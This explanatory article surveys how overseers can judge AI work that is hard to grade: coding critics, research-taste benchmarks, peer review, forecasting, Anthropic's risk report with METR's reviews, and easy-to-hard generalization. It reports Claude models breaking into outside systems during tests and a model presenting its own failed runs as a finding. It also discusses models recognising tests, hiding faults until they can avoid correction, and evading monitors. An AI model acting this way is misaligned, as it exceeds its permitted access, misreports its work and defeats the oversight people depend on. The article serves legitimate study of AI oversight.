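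In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained similar models to score the work of coding agents. Models that learned only from benchmark attempts did no better than chance at predicting outcomes in real use. Given one success and one failure from real use, they ranked the success higher 45% to 48% of the time. Gaps in the tests may not be the only cause, since real users also change their requests partway through, which rarely happens in a benchmark.

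Training on real outcomes worked better, particularly on *code survival*, the share of an agent's lines that remain in the final merged version. Code survival was a better training signal than whether the project merged the pull request, because a merged pull request may contain little of what the agent first wrote. But only 4% of the examples had a survival score. The score also depends on people noticing bad lines before the merge, so a fault that reviewers usually miss would count as a success.

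Another approach is to write down what the maintainers want. For FrontierCode, the benchmark with the warning function, more than 20 maintainers wrote marking schemes for 150 tasks from their own projects. Besides running ordinary tests, a scheme can limit which files a change may touch and have an AI judge mark the change's style. One check runs the tests written by the model being assessed on the old code and requires them to fail, which would have exposed the empty tests in *Merged, Not Measured*. The maintainers tried to cheat their schemes with deliberately bad solutions, and tightened any scheme that accepted one. When Cognition released the benchmark in June 2026, the best model scored 13% on the hardest 50 tasks.

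Cognition, which sells a coding agent, claims that FrontierCode wrongly accepts 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro. The method brings some of a maintainer's judgment into a check that can run without the maintainer. But each task took its author more than 40 hours, and a marking scheme for one task can't be used to mark another. A maintainer could read a new pull request in much less time than it would take to write a scheme to mark it.

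## Scientific judgment: choosing between research proposals and reviewing papers

People choosing between research proposals have only the text and their own expectations to go on, because nobody has done the work yet. A maintainer, by contrast, can run a code change before deciding whether to merge it. If AI companies want AI systems to do safety research, the systems will have to choose between proposals too.

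*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. A label records which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred, and a model scores a point for picking the same one.

### How researchers made the answer key

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work backwards from each proposal to a question that could have prompted it, added some of their own, and kept 45 questions. The same model wrote about 80 candidate proposals per question, and several rounds of filtering left three for each, or 135 in total. One proposal was to study whether an AI system trying to get past its monitors would benefit from what it can observe while running, such as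 delays.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, where 1 meant typical AI output and 5 meant something a full-time safety researcher might have proposed. Four researchers worked on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong.

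For the final set, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs reduced the total to 92.

### Why the agreement figures differ

Baig and colleagues measured how far other researchers shared a preference by comparing it with the scores of the two people who had discussed the same question separately. The agreement therefore can't come from one researcher persuading another.

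| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final 92 pairs | 77% |
| The 50 final pairs in which one other researcher scored both proposals | 83% |

Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed about as often as expected by chance (50%). Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. Agreement rose only for strongly held preferences, perhaps because talking to a colleague showed researchers which of their opinions were shaky. The 68% may be partly luck, since it is the highest of six figures (three levels of confidence, before and after discussion) and comes from only about 60 comparisons.

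The rise to 77% comes mainly from excluding close calls. Among strongly held preferences between proposals that address different questions, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

Most of the final pairs combine proposals for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers who could serve as a check, and counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. If a strict marker scored the better proposal and a lenient one scored the worse, the worse proposal can come out ahead. That can't happen when one person scores both, which may be why agreement was 83% on the pairs where one person did. But there are only 50 such pairs among the 92, and they may be easier to judge.

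Two of the ten researchers also supplied most of the answer key. Their preferences account for 38 and 27 of the 92 labels, and four of the others supplied no labels.

### Models that score close to chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 19 people answered by tossing coins, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, so we can learn very little from the ranking of the models.

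Other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs that combined different questions. It therefore got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is much worse than guessing. In those pairs, both proposals respond to the same question, and models tended to choose the more direct response. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on directness. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

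Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol matched only 51% and 48% of the labels on this test, even though they were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

Critics objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 wrote at most a few thousand tokens and couldn't look anything up. Unlike the models, the researchers had also talked to a colleague. One of the benchmark's makers replied that a capable reasoning model should gain more from extra thinking time than from a staged discussion. But he accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

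More time would remove only some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues transcribed the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and ease should count. Running the experiments could settle many of the factual disputes, but not the disputes about how to weigh these criteria.

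### When experts agree and are wrong

TASTE's answer key records what researchers preferred, so a high score can't show that a model picks better research. Suppose two researchers judge independently and each picks the better proposal with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 77% when p is about 87% or about 13%, so researchers who were usually wrong would agree just as often as researchers who were usually right. Nobody thinks safety researchers are that bad, but we can't rule it out from the agreement rate alone. Shared mistakes would raise that rate further.

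A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with them. A model could also gain points without judging research. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' scores and comments, some improved and others didn't, and the models often relied on shortcuts such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training on many such labels might mostly teach a model to predict the researchers' preferences rather than to judge research.

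TASTE also can't measure a model's false acceptance rate, because the model has to choose one proposal from each pair. Choosing the better of two proposals that nobody should fund is scored as correct.

One way to test a proposal is to carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either a human expert or an AI model. Reviewers who read only the ideas had favoured the AI-written ones. Once the ideas had been carried out, the scores of the AI-written ideas fell more than those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The final scores were still reviewers' opinions, but the reviewers could now see results.

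### Citations and experimental results as answer keys

In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) tried to avoid relying on expert opinion by using citations. They took 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, and ranked them by how fast they gained citations over their first 15 months. They then gave a model short descriptions of two papers' methods, without results, and had it recommend one project. They combined many such choices into a ranking and compared it with the ranking by citations.

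All the models tested did poorly, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Explicitly telling a model to maximise citations didn't help. There was no human baseline, so we don't know whether experts would do better.

A computer can count citations easily, and the count doesn't depend on a panel's taste. But it measures how quickly other researchers mention a paper, which Mahajan and colleagues point out may depend more on the authors' prestige or access to computing power than on the choice of project. A method that others can adopt immediately also gathers citations faster than a careful negative result. The sample included only published papers with at least 20 citations, so the test couldn't show whether a model would recognise an idea that would fail.

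Experimental results make a better answer key when someone has already chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

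This is consistent with the TASTE results, because Sherburn's models had a fixed problem and could learn from each experiment, whereas TASTE tests judgment about which project is worth starting. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar difference in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

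Even when an experiment produces a score, people have to decide how to summarise it. Sherburn found that the best models' advantage, measured by computation saved, had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their advantage in final performance on the same tasks doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration.

### Two committees, one paper

Peer review comes after the work is finished, so reviewers can read the results. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice measured how consistent its reviewing is by sending some papers to two independent committees.

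In 2014 the organisers had two committees review the same 166 papers, and the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. In 2021 they repeated this with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Both times, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The process was already fairly arbitrary in 2014, and the more than fivefold growth in submissions by 2021 doesn't seem to have made it much more so.

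Agreement on 77% of papers is less impressive than TASTE's 77%. Both committees reject most papers, so if each accepted 23% at random, they would still agree about 65% of the time. In TASTE, random choices agree only half the time. However, TASTE leaves out close calls, while a conference has to decide on every paper it receives.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had organised the 2014 experiment, later checked how often the papers had been cited. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but correlated somewhat among rejected ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers and bad at identifying the best. The result gives little support for using review scores as an answer key for excellent research. However, citations are a flawed measure of quality, as TastyBench shows, and a correlation is harder to detect among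 accepted papers because they all have fairly high scores.

People who know the papers well disagree too. In a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed roughly a third of the time.

In a more recent experiment at ICLR 2025, another large AI conference, Thakkar and colleagues tried to improve the reviews themselves. They gave randomly chosen reviewers AI-written feedback on their drafts, for example asking them to make a vague criticism specific. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. A more informative review helps the authors, but it can still recommend the wrong decision. To test whether the feedback leads to better decisions, the organisers would need to combine it with a second committee, or with later evidence about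 which papers were right.

### What it costs to repeat the experiments

Reviewers mostly judge what a paper reports and seldom repeat the work. Repeating it is a stronger check but can cost much more. In 2013, the organisers of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer papers. By the end in 2021, they had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers for about $2 million. This averages about $40,000 per completed experiment, including spending on those they had to abandon.

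Much of the difficulty came before the laboratory work. None of the 193 experiments had a published description detailed enough for another team to repeat it without asking the original researchers, and for about a third of the experiments those researchers gave no useful help or didn't reply.

The project found that the typical effect was 85% smaller than in the original paper, and that 46% of the effects held up on a measure that combined several criteria. Peer reviewers had approved all of these papers. A failed replication doesn't prove that they wrongly accepted a paper, because the second team may have used slightly different cells or made its own mistakes. Even a successful replication doesn't show that the experiment was worth doing, or that a treatment that works in mice will work in people.

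AI research should be easier to check, because a computer can often rerun an experiment. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that do parts of the research process on their own. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the records needed to reproduce a particular run, such as random seeds, for only 38%. An overseer with only the code can rerun the system, but could get a different result and not learn whether the reported one was typical or the best of many attempts.

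### Marking AI research by hand at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work and graded their output by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October. The tasks included planning research projects and designing graphics, and the staff wrote a list of requirements for each task. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

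A score of 65% still meant a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who checked only the arithmetic could have missed this mistake, because catching it required asking why the answers were missing.

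In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported another round in November with newer models. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On a data centre analysis, two Claude models reached the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

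The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This matters for oversight because people often save time by having a model review its own work or a similar model's. A reviewer with this bias would pass weak work and might reject a good correction. The finding depends on the judgment of Epoch's staff, who decided which work was better, though they could point to specific requirements that the models' work had missed.

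Human graders may have a similar bias. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which an agent tackles the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its attempt. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't have found the answer online. The authors have spent months on the question, so few people are better placed to notice a mistake. But they know an AI system did the work, and they may prefer their own approach. The study covered only two papers, too few to measure how much that preference affected the grades.

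## Strategic judgment: forecasts and decisions to release a model

Researchers can grade an agent's attempt at the question in their own unpublished paper, but strategic advice may never get a reliable grade, even years later. Suppose an AI company asks an AI system whether to release a new model now or test it for three more months. The system recommends releasing it, the company does so, and a year passes without a disaster.

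The company still doesn't know whether the advice was good. A serious problem could take longer than a year to appear. Nobody will ever know what three more months of testing would have found, because the company could take only one of the two options. A quiet year is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. A quiet year had a 99% chance if the risk of disaster was 1%, and a 95% chance if it was 5%. Someone who had thought these two figures equally likely should now consider the 1% figure 51% likely.

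Acting on advice can also change the result. If the system had warned that criminals would use the model to attack hospitals, the company might have blocked such requests and prevented the attacks. Anyone who then compared the warning with what happened would count it as a false alarm.

### Forecasts that resolve

The easiest part of strategic advice to check is a forecast that a specific event will happen by a specific date. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

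The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Without the squaring, the same person would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

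Forecasters' scores are informative only over many questions. Suppose unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time and another says 60%. The first has the better expected score, but only by 0.01 per question, and it takes about 340 questions before the expected gap is twice the random variation.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI models and people on questions whose answers become known later. In October 2025, it reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. It projected from the trend that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a margin of error of more than a year.

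Expert forecasts about AI itself have a mixed record. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025, so those forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84. One bad miss is a reason for caution about the forecasters' predictions of faster or stranger developments, though it doesn't prove that they reasoned badly.

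Even an excellent forecaster can't fully settle whether the company should release the model. The company needs one forecast of what will happen if it releases the model and another of what will happen if it waits, but it can only ever check the forecast for the option it chooses. A good record of forecasting elections and inflation is also only indirect evidence of skill at judging a catastrophe that has never happened.

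### Contradictions that show before the outcome

An overseer who can't wait for the outcome can check a system's forecasts for contradictions. Suppose the system gives a 30% chance that a rival will release a certain model by June and a 20% chance that it will do so by December. At least one figure must be wrong, because any release by June is also a release by December.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures a contradiction by how much a bettor could win from it. If a system gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, a bettor can sell it a 60-cent ticket on each outcome that pays $1 if it wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues also found that models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores.

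That correlation makes the check useful for comparing forecasters, but a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. A forecaster that gave every disaster a 1% chance of happening and a 99% chance of not happening would pass the check on opposites, even if disasters were far more likely than that. If developers trained a model to pass consistency checks, it could learn to make mistakes that are consistent with one another, which might weaken the correlation with accuracy.

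### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of its models as they stood on 15 July. The models included Claude Mythos 5 and the somewhat more capable Model 2, which Anthropic had not released but its staff used heavily. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against people's intentions, was low. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company had rated the chance of its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in the new assessment.

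Neither phrase is based on a count of past disasters. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's first report of this kind, Sam Bowman explained why the company calls it a risk report. In other fields, a "safety case" implies rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have yet.

Without such statistics, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its conclusion from eight claims. They include the following:

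- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
- If a model did have such a hidden fault, Anthropic's precautions would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.

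No single test covers all of these claims. Researchers can measure how often a monitoring program catches a planted violation, but that doesn't test the last claim, which is about dangers nobody has thought of.

### What METR could see

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced better access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR says no conclusions changed during the publication process. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had used other material from the company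 as well as drafts of the report.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its goals, but this reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even a careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

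Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. A review based on a company's own report can find gaps in the argument, but it can't easily find facts that the company has missed. For example, on 30 July that year Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had initially missed, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

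Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. METR's request for evidence led Anthropic to a gap that nobody could have found by reading the company's account of the first search.

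The judgment that capabilities were limited is also hard to check. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but couldn't establish one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. By November, METR had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

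Tests of a model's behaviour can also mislead because the model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in March, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, given this possibility. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility among four limitations of the argument. Measuring the false acceptance rate of reviews like METR's would require some reports known to be wrong.

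### A right conclusion from poor evidence

An overseer can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. Anthropic said in its February report that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) found that a staff survey cited in the report was too small and badly framed to be much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

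METR had much more access for its next review of this risk, in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic would become concerned if progress became twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. Anthropic judged that this hadn't happened, though with less confidence than before. A computer can't measure this directly, because nobody can observe how much progress Anthropic would have made in the same year without AI.

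More access didn't remove the need for judgment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Other readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but can't retrace most of its reasoning.

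### Ten studies, or one study ten times

Bowkis and colleagues use the term *overall safety assessment* for a judgment, based on many pieces of evidence, of how likely an AI system is to be safe. A risk report is one example. They argue that such a judgment can be badly wrong even when every study behind it is correct, because the studies may share a weakness.

Suppose an overseer starts with even odds that a model is safe, then reads ten favourable studies, each of which would double those odds on its own. If the studies are independent, the overseer should double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. If all ten repeat the same evidence, the overseer should double the odds only once, to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

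| Separate pieces of evidence among the ten studies | Odds of safety | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |

The overseer's estimate of the danger thus varies more than 300-fold, though the ten studies and their results are the same in every row.

Overlap is usually harder to spot than ten copies of one result. Suppose a safe model passes every test, while an unsafe one has a 10% chance of recognising all the tests and passing every one. Otherwise, the unsafe model passes each test half the time, by luck. It then has about a 10.1% chance of passing ten tests, nearly all of it from recognising them. If a model was as likely to be safe as unsafe before testing, ten passes make it about 91% likely to be safe. A thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly change that figure, so the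 overseer would do better to investigate whether models can recognise the tests.

This matters for Anthropic's report, which supports its claim that severe, hidden, general misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" if they were independent. But if earlier models also hid their faults during tests, the experience with those models and the tests of the current ones would both be misleading for the same reason.

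Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of overlap. Studies may share assumptions and methods, human reviewers may share biases, and AI systems that do the research may share training data or even be copies of one model. The August report includes a review by Claude, which could have some of the same blind spots as the Claude models it assessed.

Overlap can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. Checking pairs of studies for overlap isn't enough, because three or more studies can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent.

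An overseer could ask an AI system to pick out the few most important studies, which would leave less overlap to untangle, but the overseer would then depend on the system's choice. Another method is to draw a network showing which conclusions depend on which assumptions. This helps with overlaps that somebody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate and similar methods can yet solve the problem, because they lack a satisfactory way of recombining uncertain answers that overlap. (They discuss training on easier proxy tasks as an alternative.)

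### Whether later evidence will correct the mistakes

Scientists have often been wrong together, as physicists were about the aether, and still made progress, because later experiments exposed mistakes that earlier reviewers had missed. Alignment researchers might likewise correct an overconfident assessment as evidence accumulates.

Bowkis and colleagues accept the history but doubt that it applies to alignment. Repeated testing works well when hypotheses are easy to test, as in much of physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, a mistaken assessment may cause harm before anyone corrects it, so a company needs to get the assessment right the first time.

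This argument is strongest for models that can hide their faults and do irreversible damage. Developers do get useful warnings from current models. Bowkis and colleagues note that these models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests were warnings of this kind, and Anthropic could investigate them and change its precautions.

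But developers can rely on such warnings only if small failures come before large ones. A model that behaved well until it could avoid correction would give no early warning, and Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. Outside reviews also tend to come late. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review three months after the date the report covered, and Anthropic's staff used Model 2 in the meantime.

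## Experiments that train on easy problems and test on hard ones

If people can't reliably judge an AI system's hardest work, developers could train the system on easier work and hope that the skill carries over, which is called easy-to-hard generalization. Bowkis and colleagues describe this as one of two approaches to tasks that are hard to supervise. The other is to use methods such as debate. If the skill carried over predictably, nobody would need to grade the hard work.

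Researchers can test this idea on problems that have known answers and are ordered by difficulty. Some studies train solvers and count how many hard problems the solvers get right. Others train *evaluators*, models that score another model's answers, which is closer to what an overseer has to do.

### Solvers that see only easy examples

An early and optimistic result came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model also gets from easy data:

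(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

These experiments compare a model's accuracy on hard test questions without training, after training on easy questions and after training on hard ones. Suppose a model gets 50% right without training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones. Training on easy questions then gives 80% of the improvement that training on hard ones does.

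Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, experts' ratings, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how badly smaller models did on a question. "Training" often meant only putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The table gives some of the results for Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

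| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Share of benefit from easy examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |
| Trivia that combines facts (StrategyQA) | 1 or 2 facts | 4 or 5 facts | 72% ± 93 |

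The main finding was that training on easy data gives 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard data, but only the school science estimate is precise. The other three sets had 333 to 603 hard questions each, and the ratio is difficult to estimate when training on hard data helps only a little. For the trivia questions, we can't rule out that easy examples gave none of the benefit.

The benefit also shrank as the gap between training and test problems grew. On college science questions, grade 8 examples gave 74% of the benefit and grade 3 examples gave 57%. Still, easy data can be the better choice when people often mislabel hard data. In one test on the college questions, easy data worked better once 10% of its labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

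Hase and colleagues suggest that ten easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from its original training, for easy and hard questions alike, rather than teaching it new skills. If so, the result is weak evidence about problems the model doesn't yet know how to solve. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the models' original training data, so some correct answers to hard questions may have come from memory.

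### Ranking problems by what models get wrong

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reached a less hopeful conclusion. Kordi and colleagues ranked problems with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simple version they used, a model with ability θ (theta) answers a question of difficulty β (beta) correctly with probability

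1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability (θ) equals the question's difficulty (β), a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher and an 88% chance when it is two units higher. A program searches for the values of θ and β that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. If only the strongest models get a question right, it receives a high β, even if it looks simple to a person.

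Kordi and colleagues used a public leaderboard's results for more than 4,300 models on each of six datasets. They sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped most on the neighbouring groups, and when the gap in difficulty was large, the models sometimes did worse than before training. But on the school science questions, training on any group made almost no difference to performance on the others. On the arithmetic word problems, Qwen models improved moderately across groups, while Llama models mostly didn't.

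### How both results can be right

People and models find different questions hard. One grade 3 science question falls in the hardest tenth for models. It asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. A grade 8 question about the drawbacks of dams falls in the easiest tenth. The number of reasoning steps correlates moderately with difficulty for models on the word problems (0.49), but hardly at all on a set of competition mathematics problems (−0.08).

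Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer, because many questions that people find easy are hard for models. That objection is fair if we want to know whether models can build on what they already do well. But the human measures of difficulty that Hase and colleagues used may be more relevant to oversight, because an overseer has to label the training data and can label whatever people find easy.

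The two studies also use different baselines. The earlier one compares the gain from easy training with the gain from hard training, while the later one compares easy training with no training. Suppose a model scores 80% on hard questions without training, 81% after hard training and 80.9% after easy training. Easy data gives 90% of the benefit by the earlier measure, but adds only 0.9 points by the later one, which looks like a failure to transfer. Kordi and colleagues left out results from training and testing on the same group, so we can't tell how much hard training would have helped on the hardest questions.

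The studies also started with different kinds of models. The Llama 2 model had not learned to follow instructions, and it solved 5% of the word problems with no examples and 56% with eight. Part of that rise probably came from seeing how to set out an answer, which an easy example shows as well as a hard one. Hase and colleagues checked this on two other datasets with trivially simple examples in the right format, and found that the content of the examples also mattered. The models in the later study already followed instructions, so they had less to gain. All of them got worse when trained on the official solutions to the competition problems, so Kordi and colleagues had to replace those solutions with ones in the models' own style.

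### An evaluator trained on easier mathematics

A model that can't solve a hard problem may still recognise a good solution. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. Their solvers and evaluators were the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model.

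The evaluators were *reward models*, which give each solution a score. In the main experiments, they learned from people's judgments of individual steps in solutions to easy problems. They then scored solutions to problems at every level of difficulty.

Sun and colleagues first used the scores to select answers. The solver writes many solutions to a problem, the evaluator scores each one, and the answer with the highest total score is chosen. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and two give 15. A simple majority vote would choose 12. But if the evaluator scores the first three at 0.2 each and the other two at 0.9 each, 15 has the higher total, 1.8 to 0.6.

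With 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger model reached 52.5% on a test set of 500 problems from all levels. A simple majority of 256 solutions reached at most 46%, though some of the difference may come from using more solutions. The evaluator's advantage over a simple majority was greater on the hard levels. The 7-billion-parameter evaluator also improved the choice among the 34-billion-parameter solver's solutions, which is encouraging for cases where the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees.

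Sun and colleagues then used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The table shows how many test problems the smaller solver got right in one attempt, for each of two starting sets of easy solutions. The counts follow from the published percentages, which imply 238 easy and 262 hard test problems.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter solver | Easy solved, first set | Hard solved, first set | Easy solved, second set | Hard solved, second set |
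|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating easy solutions | 67 | 32 | 105 | 39 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, using known answers | 100 | 37 | 121 | 40 |
| Or reinforcement learning on all problems, adding the evaluator's scores | 108 | 39 | 128 | 42 |

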